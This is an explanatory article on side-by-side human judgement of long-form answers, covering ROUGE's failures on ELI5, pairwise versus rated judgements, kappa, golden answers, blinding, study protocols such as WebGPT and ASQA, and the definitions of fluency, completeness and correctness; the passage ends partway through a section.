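# Side-by-side human judgement of long answers: overall impression, completeness and correctness against a golden answer

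## Why long answers are judged in pairs

Long-form question answering means answering a question with a paragraph or more of explanation, instead of a name, a date or a phrase. To compare two systems, evaluators often show human judges one answer from each and ask which is better. This is called a side-by-side (or pairwise) judgement. The judges may compare the answers as wholes, on single qualities such as completeness and correctness, or both. Many evaluators also give them a golden answer, which is a trusted answer to the same question that serves as the standard.

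Short answers don't need side-by-side human judgement, because a program can compare them with a stored answer, such as "1989" for "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" That doesn't work for "Why did the Berlin Wall fall?", since two good answers might have almost no sentences in common. One might begin with Gorbachev and another with the protests in Leipzig.

Many questions have correct answers of several lengths, so length alone does not separate the two kinds of question. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, defines a long-form question by what the asker needs. The question must express a single, well-defined need for information that takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to meet. This excludes requests for personal advice or creative writing, and any question that a single fact or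 a yes or no would settle.

### ELI5 and the failure of word overlap

*ELI5* (2019), by Fan, Jernite and colleagues, introduced the first large dataset of questions that need long answers. It contains 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. Nearly half of the questions ask why something is so. The answers average about 130 words, compared with two in TriviaQA and three in SQuAD, which are datasets of short factual questions.

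For each question, the researchers used the answer with the most votes as the reference, although readers had also voted up at least one other answer for 63% of the questions. They then scored systems with ROUGE, a family of measures from summarisation research that count the words and word sequences a text shares with a reference. One variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

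Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested whether the score used on the public ELI5 leaderboard measured answer quality. They built a system that topped the leaderboard, then applied the same score to texts that no reader would accept as answers.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L on ELI5 validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that looks up documents before writing | 16.1 |
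| An answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system that looks up documents | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems did. The top system also scored higher than people, so Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers its answers beside the human ones. Contrary to the ROUGE-L ranking, the volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties.

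The reasons are fairly plain. A copied question contains the topic words that almost any answer will contain, and longer texts pick up more overlap. Good answers, meanwhile, overlap little with one another, because a question like "What causes traffic?" has many. (Reddit may exaggerate this a bit: people who post late in a thread can read the earlier answers and try to add something different.)

More sophisticated measures have not made the approach reliable. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers, then tried 12 automatic measures on the task, including some that compare meaning as well as wording. None reliably matched the experts' choices. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark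 and Sellam conclude that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended. Human readers do better because they can see that two differently worded explanations are both good.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

If those readers rated each answer separately on a scale, say from 1 to 7, they would use the scale differently. One judge might give a 5 where another gives a 6, so an average of their ratings would reflect the judges' habits as well as the quality of the answers. A scale is also coarse, and two answers may both deserve a 6 although one is slightly better. Comparing the answers directly needs no shared scale and makes small differences easier to see. The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a method based on the assumption that people compare two things more reliably than they assess one.

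The cleanest test of that assumption is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them, using the same criteria. The researchers turned each expert's verdicts into a ranking and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

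The gain looks smaller for text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

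| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Asking translators to choose the better of two translations barely improved on having them judge one at a time, though it cost about a third less. Results improved more when translators saw both translations together and also marked the errors in each. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 67.5% of the time if they saw the translations together, compared with 27% if they saw them separately.

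Comparison does not always make judgements more reliable. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ranking was more reliable than a rating scale when judges assessed the coherence of summaries, but not when they assessed repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, and the judges could not declare a tie, so they had to rank practically equal texts, probably in an arbitrary order.

The two procedures can also produce different results for the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot responses. The ratings and the comparisons disagreed in about 59% of pairs, and most of these disagreements involved ties. In 27.5% of pairs the two ratings were equal but the comparison produced a winner, as one would expect if the scale is too coarse. In another 17.5% the ratings differed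 but the comparison was a tie. In 14% the two methods produced opposite winners, which a coarse scale cannot explain.

A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. The verdict "A is better" can apply to two excellent answers or two terrible ones, and it doesn't show how large the gap is. In the ELI5 experiments, judges preferred the best trained model's answers to those of a simpler language model in at least 91% of comparisons. Yet when Fan, Jernite and colleagues checked a sample against supporting documents, they found only 19% of the best model's answers fully accurate. Judges also preferred that model, in 57% of comparisons, to a system that copied sentences from web pages, although 40% of the copied answers were accurate.

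Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between selecting the best model and measuring how good it is. Side-by-side judgement can select the best model, but measuring its quality requires an outside standard. Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which the experts agreed closely as their standard, to tie the ranking to a five-point scale. For long answers, the standard is usually a golden answer.

### The golden answer and the three questions

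Suppose someone asks why stale biscuits go soft while stale bread goes hard. ELI5 has a version of this question about Oreos. The golden answer might be that a biscuit is drier than the air around it, so it takes up moisture and softens, while bread is moister than the air, so it loses moisture and hardens. This answer has two key points, which are pieces of information that a good answer should contain.

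Now take two answers from two systems. Answer A explains the biscuit clearly and accurately but never mentions the bread. Answer B explains both, and adds that biscuits also soften because their sugar melts at room temperature, which is false. A judge might face three questions about this pair:

- Which answer is more complete? B, because it contains both key points.
- Which answer is more correct? A, because everything in it is true.
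- Which answer is better overall? That depends on whether the judge minds the missing half more than the false sentence.

The last verdict is the overall impression. Two careful judges could agree on every fact about these answers and still differ on it, because they give different weight to different qualities. Xu and colleagues found that their experts often disagreed for this reason, and they urge researchers to ask about qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of relying on a single overall score.

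The golden answer helps mainly with the first two questions. Without it, a judge who knows nothing about stale bread may not notice that anything is missing from answer A. Most of Krishna and colleagues' volunteers were computer science students, and the volunteers reported that they often did not know the topic well enough to tell whether an answer was right. For *LFQA-E*, a set of 7,323 comparisons of long answers, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) therefore gave every judge a reference answer that experts had checked, and asked which of the two answers covered more of its key information.

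### Measuring agreement between judges

If the verdicts are to count as evidence, a second judge should mostly reach the same ones. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

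Observed agreement is the percentage agreement written as a fraction. Expected agreement is what the two judges would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Say two judges look at 100 pairs, must choose A or B each time, and each choose A half the time. By luck they would both say A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say B in another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they in fact agree on 70 pairs, then

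kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4

Chance alone would produce agreement on 50 of the 100 pairs. The judges agreed on 20 more, out of a possible 50 more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

The same 70% agreement can give a different kappa if judges may also declare a tie. When they use all three verdicts equally often, the agreement expected by chance falls to 33% and kappa rises to 0.55. So raw agreement percentages from studies that allow ties are not comparable with those from studies that forbid them.

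Kappa can also be low when judges agree on most pairs, if one verdict dominates. If both judges prefer system A in 90% of pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, encountered it where nearly all the ratings fell into one category. Some researchers, including Jahan and colleagues, therefore use Gwet's AC1, which is more stable in such cases. Kappa is best read alongside the raw percentage of agreement and the share of each verdict.

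There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common convention that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. In *LFQA-E*, pairs of judges who had a golden answer reached about 0.65.

### Human verdicts as the standard for automatic judges

Language models now do much of the comparing that people used to do, because they are faster and cheaper. Researchers decide whether to trust a model judge largely by checking its verdicts against human ones. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support systems, is typical in using as its benchmark the rate at which people agreed with each other in an earlier chatbot study, roughly 63% when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when the researchers left them out.

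Language models' judgements of long answers often match people's only loosely. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, picked the answer people had preferred 69% of the time, while a simple statistical formula combining nine quality scores did so 68% of the time. Newer models don't always match people closely either. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers to doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them, and several language models then judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. On average, the rankings from Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with the specialists' at 0.47 and those from Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling the verdicts of several models gave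 a correlation of −0.07.

All of these figures measure agreement with human judges, on the assumption that the judges are right. Gehrmann and colleagues object that researchers routinely make this assumption even though human evaluation has serious problems. If the judges in a study tended to pick the longer answer regardless of its content, a model that did the same would score highly for agreeing with them.

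## How a side-by-side judging task is run

Before a judge sees two answers, the evaluator makes most of the decisions, including which answers to pair, what to hide from the judge and what to ask.

### Choosing the questions and pairing the answers

Evaluators often take a random sample of questions from an existing dataset. The samples tend to be small, because long answers take time to read. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers needed about two minutes for each pair. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) also asked judges to check each answer's sources, and a comparison took about ten minutes. Larger tests need many judges. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, an average of 65 people shared the work of judging 800 pairs.

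A small random sample can miss whole subjects. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared eight question-answering systems on ten domains, including finance, biomedicine and novels, and took the same number of comparisons from each domain.

Eight systems form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2). Ru and colleagues had judges compare each pair once in each of ten domains, which makes 280 comparisons. Each system appeared in 70 of them, but only ten were against any one other system.

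The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added, so evaluators look for ways to make fewer comparisons. The *Command A* researchers compared every model with one fixed competitor. This takes only one set of comparisons per model, but the other models are never compared directly, so the evaluator has to infer which is better from how each did against the competitor. Human-written answers can also serve as the competitor. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assembled human-written answers to 26,000 questions and compared each system's answers with those. A system's score then shows how it compares with human writers, which is easier to interpret than a score against another system.

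Judges can also rank several answers at once. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three reports, with ties allowed, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Ranking A above B and B above C gives three verdicts: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The expert reads three texts instead of the six they would read in three separate comparisons. However, a ranking can't record circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

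### Hiding the source and shuffling the sides

A judge who knows which answer comes from the evaluator's new system may judge it more leniently, so evaluators remove the system names and label the answers A and B. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) also hid the automatic scores and the other judges' verdicts, either of which might sway an unsure judge.

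The evaluator also has to decide which answer goes on the left. Suppose that judges who can't decide tend to pick the left-hand answer, so that it wins 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. If system X is always on the left, it will seem to beat an equally good system by 55% to 45%. If a coin toss decides the sides, X gets the advantage half the time and the disadvantage half the time:

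0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 45% = 50%

The bias still affects individual verdicts, but over many pairs it favours neither system.

The labels A and B need to be assigned at random for each pair. If A were always the same system, a judge who recognised it once could identify it in every other pair. The guidelines for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) warn annotators not to assume that A is always the same model, because the labels change from row to row.

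Removing the writer's name from an answer doesn't always hide its source. WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web, cited its sources, which Reddit users usually don't do, so Nakano and colleagues stripped the citations from WebGPT's answers before comparing the two. They acknowledged that the comparison was still not fully blind, because WebGPT wrote in a different style from Reddit users. Some Reddit answers also contained links that judges were told not to follow, which may have counted against those answers.

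Formatting can also reveal which system wrote an answer, if one model tends to use headings and bullet points and another doesn't. The annotators for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* saw the raw symbols for headings and bold type and were told to ignore them. That instruction may keep judges from rewarding the formatting, but they can still recognise it.

### What the judge may look up

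Because judges often don't know the topic, Krishna and colleagues let their volunteers use search engines and suggested that they keep to Wikipedia. Searching helps with a claim like "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but it helps less when checking an explanation takes an hour of reading or when the volunteer doesn't suspect an error.

For most of their comparisons, Nakano and colleagues did not require judges to do independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. The judges saw passages that supported each answer, and decided whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. This is closer to judging faithfulness than judging correctness. The judges rated how trustworthy the references were, but a false claim could still pass if a respectable website supported it.

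An evaluator can also give judges a golden answer. In *Text Fact Transfer* (2023), a study of rewriting rather than question answering, judges saw two outputs together with a "true output". They compared both outputs with it for style and factual accuracy, and used Google when an error wasn't obvious. A search engine helps because a golden answer can settle only the claims it covers. For example, the golden answer about stale biscuits explains moisture, but a judge would have to look elsewhere to check whether sugar melts at room temperature.

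### The questions, the options and the reasons

When evaluators ask about several qualities, they often leave the overall verdict until last. Annotators for *Command A* first scored each answer from 1 to 5, then could label common faults, and finally said which answer they preferred. This order makes judges look closely at both answers before choosing, though their earlier verdicts may influence the last one.

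In the simplest setup, judges choose A, B or a tie. Many evaluators offer five options: A is much better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better. *Command A* reports that using all five levels to compute the win rate did not change how the models ranked, so the researchers counted slight and strong preferences alike. They kept the five options because these helped annotators feel confident in their verdicts.

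Instructions can also discourage ties. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, annotators could choose "both are equal" only if they could not analyse the answers or if both were garbage. If both were good, they had to pick the better one. A tie in that study therefore usually meant that both answers were bad, though in other studies it can mean that both were good.

The same annotators had to record a spoken explanation, 20 to 35 seconds long, of why they chose one answer over the other. Other evaluators make written comments optional. Giving a reason takes extra time, but it lets the evaluator see whether a judge who preferred answer A did so for its accuracy or its clear prose.

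### Two early protocols

Krishna and colleagues ran a fairly light version of the task in 2021. They recruited 20 volunteers and showed them a question with two answers in random order. The volunteers could choose either answer or a tie on each of three questions:

- Which answers the question better, or is more relevant to it?
- Which is more coherent, or repeats itself less?
- Which is more factually correct?

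Krishna and colleagues asked volunteers with little time to prioritize the first question. As a result, one test produced 193 verdicts on that question but only 22 on coherence and 21 on correctness, which they considered too few to support a conclusion.

Another test compared two settings of the same system. The system picked each word from a smaller set of likely candidates under the cautious setting than under the freer one. The volunteers answered all three questions about equally often, and the results show why it helps to ask more than one.

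| Question | Cautious setting preferred | Freer setting preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question better | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| More coherent | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| More factually correct | 30% | 37% | 33% |

The cautious setting produced more relevant answers, and the freer setting produced more coherent ones. The volunteers were not asked about completeness or overall quality, so we can't tell which setting they would have preferred overall.

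Nakano and colleagues used a much heavier procedure later that year. They worked with contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, and gave them a video, a long instruction document and a paid trial period. For each pair, a contractor would:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references were.
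4. Mark each claim for how well supported and how relevant it was.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of claims with different levels of support, and coherence.
7. Decide which answer was more useful overall.

The instructions also suggested a rough order of priority for the last step: unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant material. This order would tend to favour the answer that leaves out the stale bread over the one that invents a fact about sugar. Krishna and colleagues gave their volunteers no such ranking and kept the three verdicts separate.

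Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdict to train their model, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the model to predict some of the other judgements, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of the final verdict. For most of the project, they required every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, contractors could go straight to the final verdict, so many of the 21,500 comparisons may have involved less checking than the full list of steps requires.

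The same researchers used a shorter version to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, so they hired new contractors who had not seen the long instructions. These judges compared the answers on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and used a search engine to check claims they did not find obvious.

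WebGPT's best model won 69% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Under the long procedure, it won 56% against answers that people had written using the same web browser. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful because the judges in that test could check references and had clear criteria, and both answers had a similar style. With the short instructions, it was harder to know why a judge had preferred one answer.

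They also compared the 69% with the score of Krishna and colleagues' system, which got 23% against human answers from Reddit (it won 14% of comparisons and tied 18%, with a tie counted as half a win). WebGPT was surely the better system, but the 46-point gap is only a rough guide to how much better, because Krishna and colleagues used the longest Reddit answer to each question instead of the most popular one, and had different judges and instructions.

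### ASQA, from verdicts to scores

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) ran a small study in *ASQA*, a paper that shares its name with a dataset of 6,316 ambiguous questions. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" is ambiguous because France had two rulers that year, owing to a revolution. A good answer names both and explains why there were two.

The researchers chose 45 questions at random and collected six answers to each. Four came from systems:

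- JPR@1 found a passage in Wikipedia and presented it unchanged as the answer.
- T5-C, a language model, wrote an answer from memory.
- T5-O-1 was the same kind of model, but it read one retrieved passage before writing.
- T5-O-5 read five retrieved passages.

People wrote the other two answers. One writer had only the question. The other also had a list of the question's possible interpretations with a short answer to each, and often background from Wikipedia.

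The researchers split the six answers to each question into three pairs and judged the pairs themselves, without knowing where the answers came from. For each pair, they decided which answer was more comprehensive, which was more fluent and which made the better overall impression. A comprehensive answer had to explain why the question was ambiguous and how the possible answers were related.

An answer received one point for a win and half a point for a tie, which is the usual rule but not the only one. The score is the share of available points, as a percentage:

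score = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Each of the six answers to a question was in exactly one pair, so each source had 45 comparisons. JPR@1's overall score of 37.8 therefore stands for 17 points:

100 × 17 / 45 = 37.8

Winning 17 comparisons and losing 28 gives the same score as winning 10, tying 14 and losing 21.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of each answer on its own, rather than side by side, by counting how many of the listed interpretations a reader could answer correctly from the text. The table below gives the results, along with the average length of each source's answers on a larger set of ASQA questions.

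| Source | Words | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPR@1 (retrieved passage) | 197 | 36.1 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| T5-C (from memory) | 63 | 8.4 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| T5-O-1 (one passage) | 63 | 25.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| T5-O-5 (five passages) | 72 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Person with only the question | 74 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 74.4 |
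| Person with the interpretations | 65 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 88.9 |

These systems are long superseded, so their ranking no longer matters. The results are still useful because they show what the design can and can't detect.

JPR@1 beat T5-O-1 on comprehensiveness, fluency and accuracy, yet it scored lower overall. Length is a plausible reason. Stelmakh and colleagues pointed out that JPR@1's answers were about three times as long as T5-O-1's, to explain why its clear lead on two automatic measures of content had not led to a better overall score. A judge might find a 197-word answer more comprehensive and still prefer a 63-word one. Judges could record that preference only in the overall verdict, because none of the separate questions covered concision.

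The difference is small, though. T5-O-1 had 18.5 points overall and JPR@1 had 17, so three ties decided in JPR@1's favour would have made them equal. Stelmakh and colleagues call the two scores similar, and with 45 questions a gap of this size could easily be luck.

T5-C is a clearer case, with 16 points for comprehensiveness and 14.5 for fluency, not far behind the other systems, but only 9.5 overall. Its answers gave the reader the correct information for only 8.4% of the interpretations. The judges probably marked it down for being wrong, which they could again do only in the overall verdict. This is a guess because they were not asked to compare the answers for correctness separately.

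The scores also depend on the opponents. Each comparison is worth one point, so the six sources shared 135 points in each column and their average score had to be 50. The two human sources won 73.5 of the points for overall impression, which left 61.5 for the four systems. T5-O-1 was the best of the four, even though its score of 41.1 was below the average. It would probably have scored above 50 in a contest without the human answers.

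Six sources can form 15 pairs, so if the researchers paired the answers at random, any two sources were compared with each other only about nine times. Most of the difference between JPR@1 and T5-O-1 therefore comes from how they did against the other four sources. This design needed only 135 comparisons, while comparing all 15 pairs on every question would have taken 675.

The blinding was probably also limited, because the judges had built or chosen the systems themselves and a long extract from Wikipedia is not hard to recognise. Stelmakh and colleagues do not mention whether they shuffled which answer appeared on the left and which on the right. They describe a version with outside judges as future work.

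### Completeness, correctness and overall impression together

ASQA's human-written answers were among the answers being compared, so the judges did not use them as golden answers. Few researchers have combined a golden answer with all three side-by-side questions. Ru and colleagues come closest. Two annotators judged each of their 280 pairs on correctness, completeness and overall quality, using a five-point scale from significantly better to significantly worse. The ten annotators were seven in-house staff and three graduate students. Their guidelines included five worked examples, each with an explanation of the verdict.

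Ru and colleagues took the unusual step of asking GPT-4 to compare each answer with the golden answer and write a critique, which the annotators read alongside the answer. This saves the annotators a lot of work, because they don't have to search two long texts for each key point. Ru and colleagues don't say whether the annotators could also read the golden answer itself. If they couldn't, they had no easy way to notice when a critique had missed something.

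GPT-4 also expanded short human answers into the long golden ones in seven of the ten domains, and it wrote the answers for two of the eight systems under comparison. Ru and colleagues used a second program to discard golden answers with claims that the source passages didn't support, so invented claims were probably rare. But GPT-4's critiques may have favored answers that resembled its own, and both annotators of a pair read them. The annotators' verdicts correlated at 0.72 for completeness, 0.70 for overall quality and 0.64 for correctness, though some of that agreement may come from the shared critiques.

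Other studies use parts of the same design. For *MedRAGChecker* (2026), graduate students with training in health sciences scored answers to medical questions for correctness, completeness and overall quality. They relied mainly on a reference answer where one existed and otherwise on their own knowledge. But they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the systems directly.

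In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), three annotators directly compared pairs of answers to 150 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and a third dataset. One answer came from the dataset, and the other was a version revised by the researchers' system. The annotators decided which covered all parts of the question more fully and which was better overall. They found the revised answer more comprehensive in about 60% of cases, but preferred it overall in about 84%. Their instructions were to consider factual precision and relevance in the overall verdict, so the revisions may have improved those qualities more than completeness. As with T5-C, a separate question about correctness would have made this clearer.

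## What fluency, completeness and correctness each ask

A separate question about correctness is useful only if everyone understands the word in the same way, and often they don't. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from two decades in which people assessed generated text. The papers used 204 names for the qualities they assessed, and grouping the names that seemed to mean the same thing left 71.

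One name also often covered several qualities. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" had 10, "coherence" had 8 and "correctness" had 4. Readers often had no way to tell which was meant, because of 478 evaluations of a single quality, 279 lacked a definition and 311 lacked the question that the judges had answered. The figure of 71 is also rough. In the last test of the sorting procedure, the five annotators who agreed best reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 on which quality a paper had measured.

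Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, cite three papers from 2020 that all reported results for "fluency". One hardly defined the word, another used it to mean that a text was grammatical, and the third used it to mean that a text was both grammatical and logical. A system could easily win on the second definition and lose on the third.

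### Sorting the criteria

Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, offer a way to pin a criterion down. Their datasheet is a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. It sorts each criterion by three questions, which come from a classification that Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) had proposed:

- Is there a point at which a text can't get any better? For grammar there is, because a text with no errors is as grammatical as it can be. For fluency there isn't, since one of two faultless texts may still read better. For some qualities, such as how specific a text is, more is better in one setting and worse in another.
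- Does the criterion concern the form of the text, its content or both?
- What does the judge compare the text with? It may be nothing beyond the text itself, the input that the system received, or something external, such as facts about the world.

Applied to long answers, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

| Criterion | Best possible answer | Form or content | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
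| Grammar | Has no errors | Form | Nothing else |
| Fluency | No fixed limit | Mainly form | Nothing else |
| Coherence | No fixed limit | Both | Nothing else |
| Completeness | Contains every required point | Content | The question or a golden answer |
| Correctness | Contains nothing false | Content | The facts |
| Faithfulness | Contains nothing unsupported | Content | A given source |
| Conciseness | Depends on the reader | Both | The question |

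The second column affects how often judges will want to declare a tie. Two answers are equally correct if neither contains a false statement, however else they differ. But well-written answers are rarely equally fluent, so a judge can nearly always find a reason to prefer one, even if only taste.

### Fluency

Fluency usually covers at least three things, and an answer can fail on any one of them while doing well on the others. Take three bad explanations of the stale biscuit:

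- "Biscuit take up moisture from air and go soft." The grammar is wrong, but anyone can follow it.
- "Biscuits go soft because they take up moisture. Bread is therefore a popular food." Each sentence is grammatical, but the second doesn't follow from the first, so the answer is incoherent.
- "Hygroscopic uptake takes the amorphous matrix through its glass transition." This is grammatical and coherent, but only a food scientist will find it easy to understand.

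Studies distinguish fluency from coherence in different ways. Stelmakh and colleagues told the people who wrote ASQA's answers that a fluent answer should be "coherent and fluent", so their idea of fluency includes coherence. Krishna and colleagues asked about coherence, which they explained partly as a lack of repetition. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021) define a coherent answer as one that doesn't contradict itself, and ask separately whether the answer is fluently written.

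Fluency separates systems less than it used to, because nearly all current models write well. Gehrmann and colleagues warned in 2022 that people often could not tell models apart by the surface of their text, and researchers seem to have changed their criteria in response. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Human evaluations of dialogue systems relied on fluency far less by the end of the period, which Yang and colleagues attribute to better models. In summarisation, researchers increasingly asked whether a summary left anything out and whether it was true. In translation, however, fluency is still among the most common criteria.

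Fluency still matters. Gehrmann and colleagues describe an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which the quality of the language had almost no correlation with how much of the source a summary covered. But only well-written summaries covered much of the source, presumably because readers can't get information out of a text they can't follow. Most systems now write well enough to be followed, so a win on fluency is little evidence that an answer is more informative.

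### Completeness

To judge which of two answers is more complete, a person has to decide what an answer should contain. Stelmakh and colleagues call an answer to an ambiguous question complete if it contains every valid short answer, and comprehensive if it also explains the ambiguity.

"Charles X and Louis-Philippe" is therefore a complete answer to the question about France in 1830, but it isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out the revolution.

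Stelmakh and colleagues also require each short answer to appear in a suitable context. One of their systems was asked when "under God" was added to the American Pledge of Allegiance. It wrote a short history of the pledge that ended with a change on June 14, 1954. That is one of the right dates, but the system left out that the change was the addition of those words. A program searching for the date would find it, but a reader wouldn't learn when the words were added.

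Cambazoglu and colleagues use "complete" and "comprehensive" for a different distinction, closer to breadth and depth. They call an answer complete if it covers every aspect of the question and comprehensive if it is detailed. An answer that lists six causes of traffic in six short phrases has breadth, while one that explains two of them thoroughly has depth. If the judging form uses only the phrase "more complete", some judges will pick the first and some the second.

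Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) have a third usage. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, "comprehensiveness" means the share of relevant facts that an answer covers, which is nearly what Stelmakh and colleagues call completeness.

Clear wording doesn't remove all the disagreement. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), five crowdworkers judged each answer after reading it with a news article and a question about the article. They rated the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information. Even when the researchers merged the three "missing" ratings into one, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) was only 0.33.

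The workers' written explanations help to show why. In one case, several of them noticed that an answer didn't mention that some sherpas might not return to work, but they disagreed on whether the omission was minor or major. Side-by-side judgement avoids this problem when one answer contains everything the other does and more, but when each answer lacks something different, the judge still has to weigh one omission against the other.

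### Correctness, faithfulness and relevance

An answer is correct if what it states is true, and faithful if a given source supports what it states. An answer is often both, but it can be either one without the other. If a website claims that sugar melts at room temperature, an answer that repeats the claim is faithful to the website but false, while an answer that rejects it is true but unfaithful.

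Gehrmann and colleagues describe a similar distinction in research on summaries. Some unfaithful statements misrepresent the source, as when a "former London mayoral candidate" becomes a "former London mayor". Others add something the source doesn't mention, which may be true and, in some uses, welcome.

Studies often ask about faithfulness but report the result as correctness. Wadhwa and colleagues asked workers to mark an answer's "correctness", but defined it as agreement with the article. The workers marked 70% of answers correct. Most of the rest were answers to questions the article didn't contain enough information to answer, where the model answered anyway instead of saying so. Some of those answers could have been true, so the result shows that the models went beyond the article, but not how often they were wrong.

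This usage has a long history. Of the four meanings of "correctness" that Howcroft and colleagues found, three were agreement with the system's input and the fourth was whether the content was appropriate; none was truth about the world. That made sense for many systems of the time, which turned data such as weather readings into text, because only the input mattered, but it makes less sense for a system that answers questions from the public.

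A third quality, relevance, is also easy to confuse with correctness. "Bread contains flour" is true, but it doesn't help someone who asked why bread goes hard. Cambazoglu and colleagues use relevance in a weak sense, where an answer is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. The history of the pledge would meet that definition. It would probably not meet the stronger one implied by Krishna and colleagues, who asked which answer "answers the question better".

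Cambazoglu and colleagues also distinguish a correct answer, which responds accurately to the question, from a factual one, which is based on things known to be true. In their example, someone asked whether aliens exist might say no, because no space agency has released evidence of them. The absence of such evidence may be a fact, but the conclusion is still open to dispute.

### Completeness as recall, correctness as precision

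The difference between completeness and correctness is easiest to see if both are written as fractions:

completeness = required points present / points required

correctness = true statements / statements made

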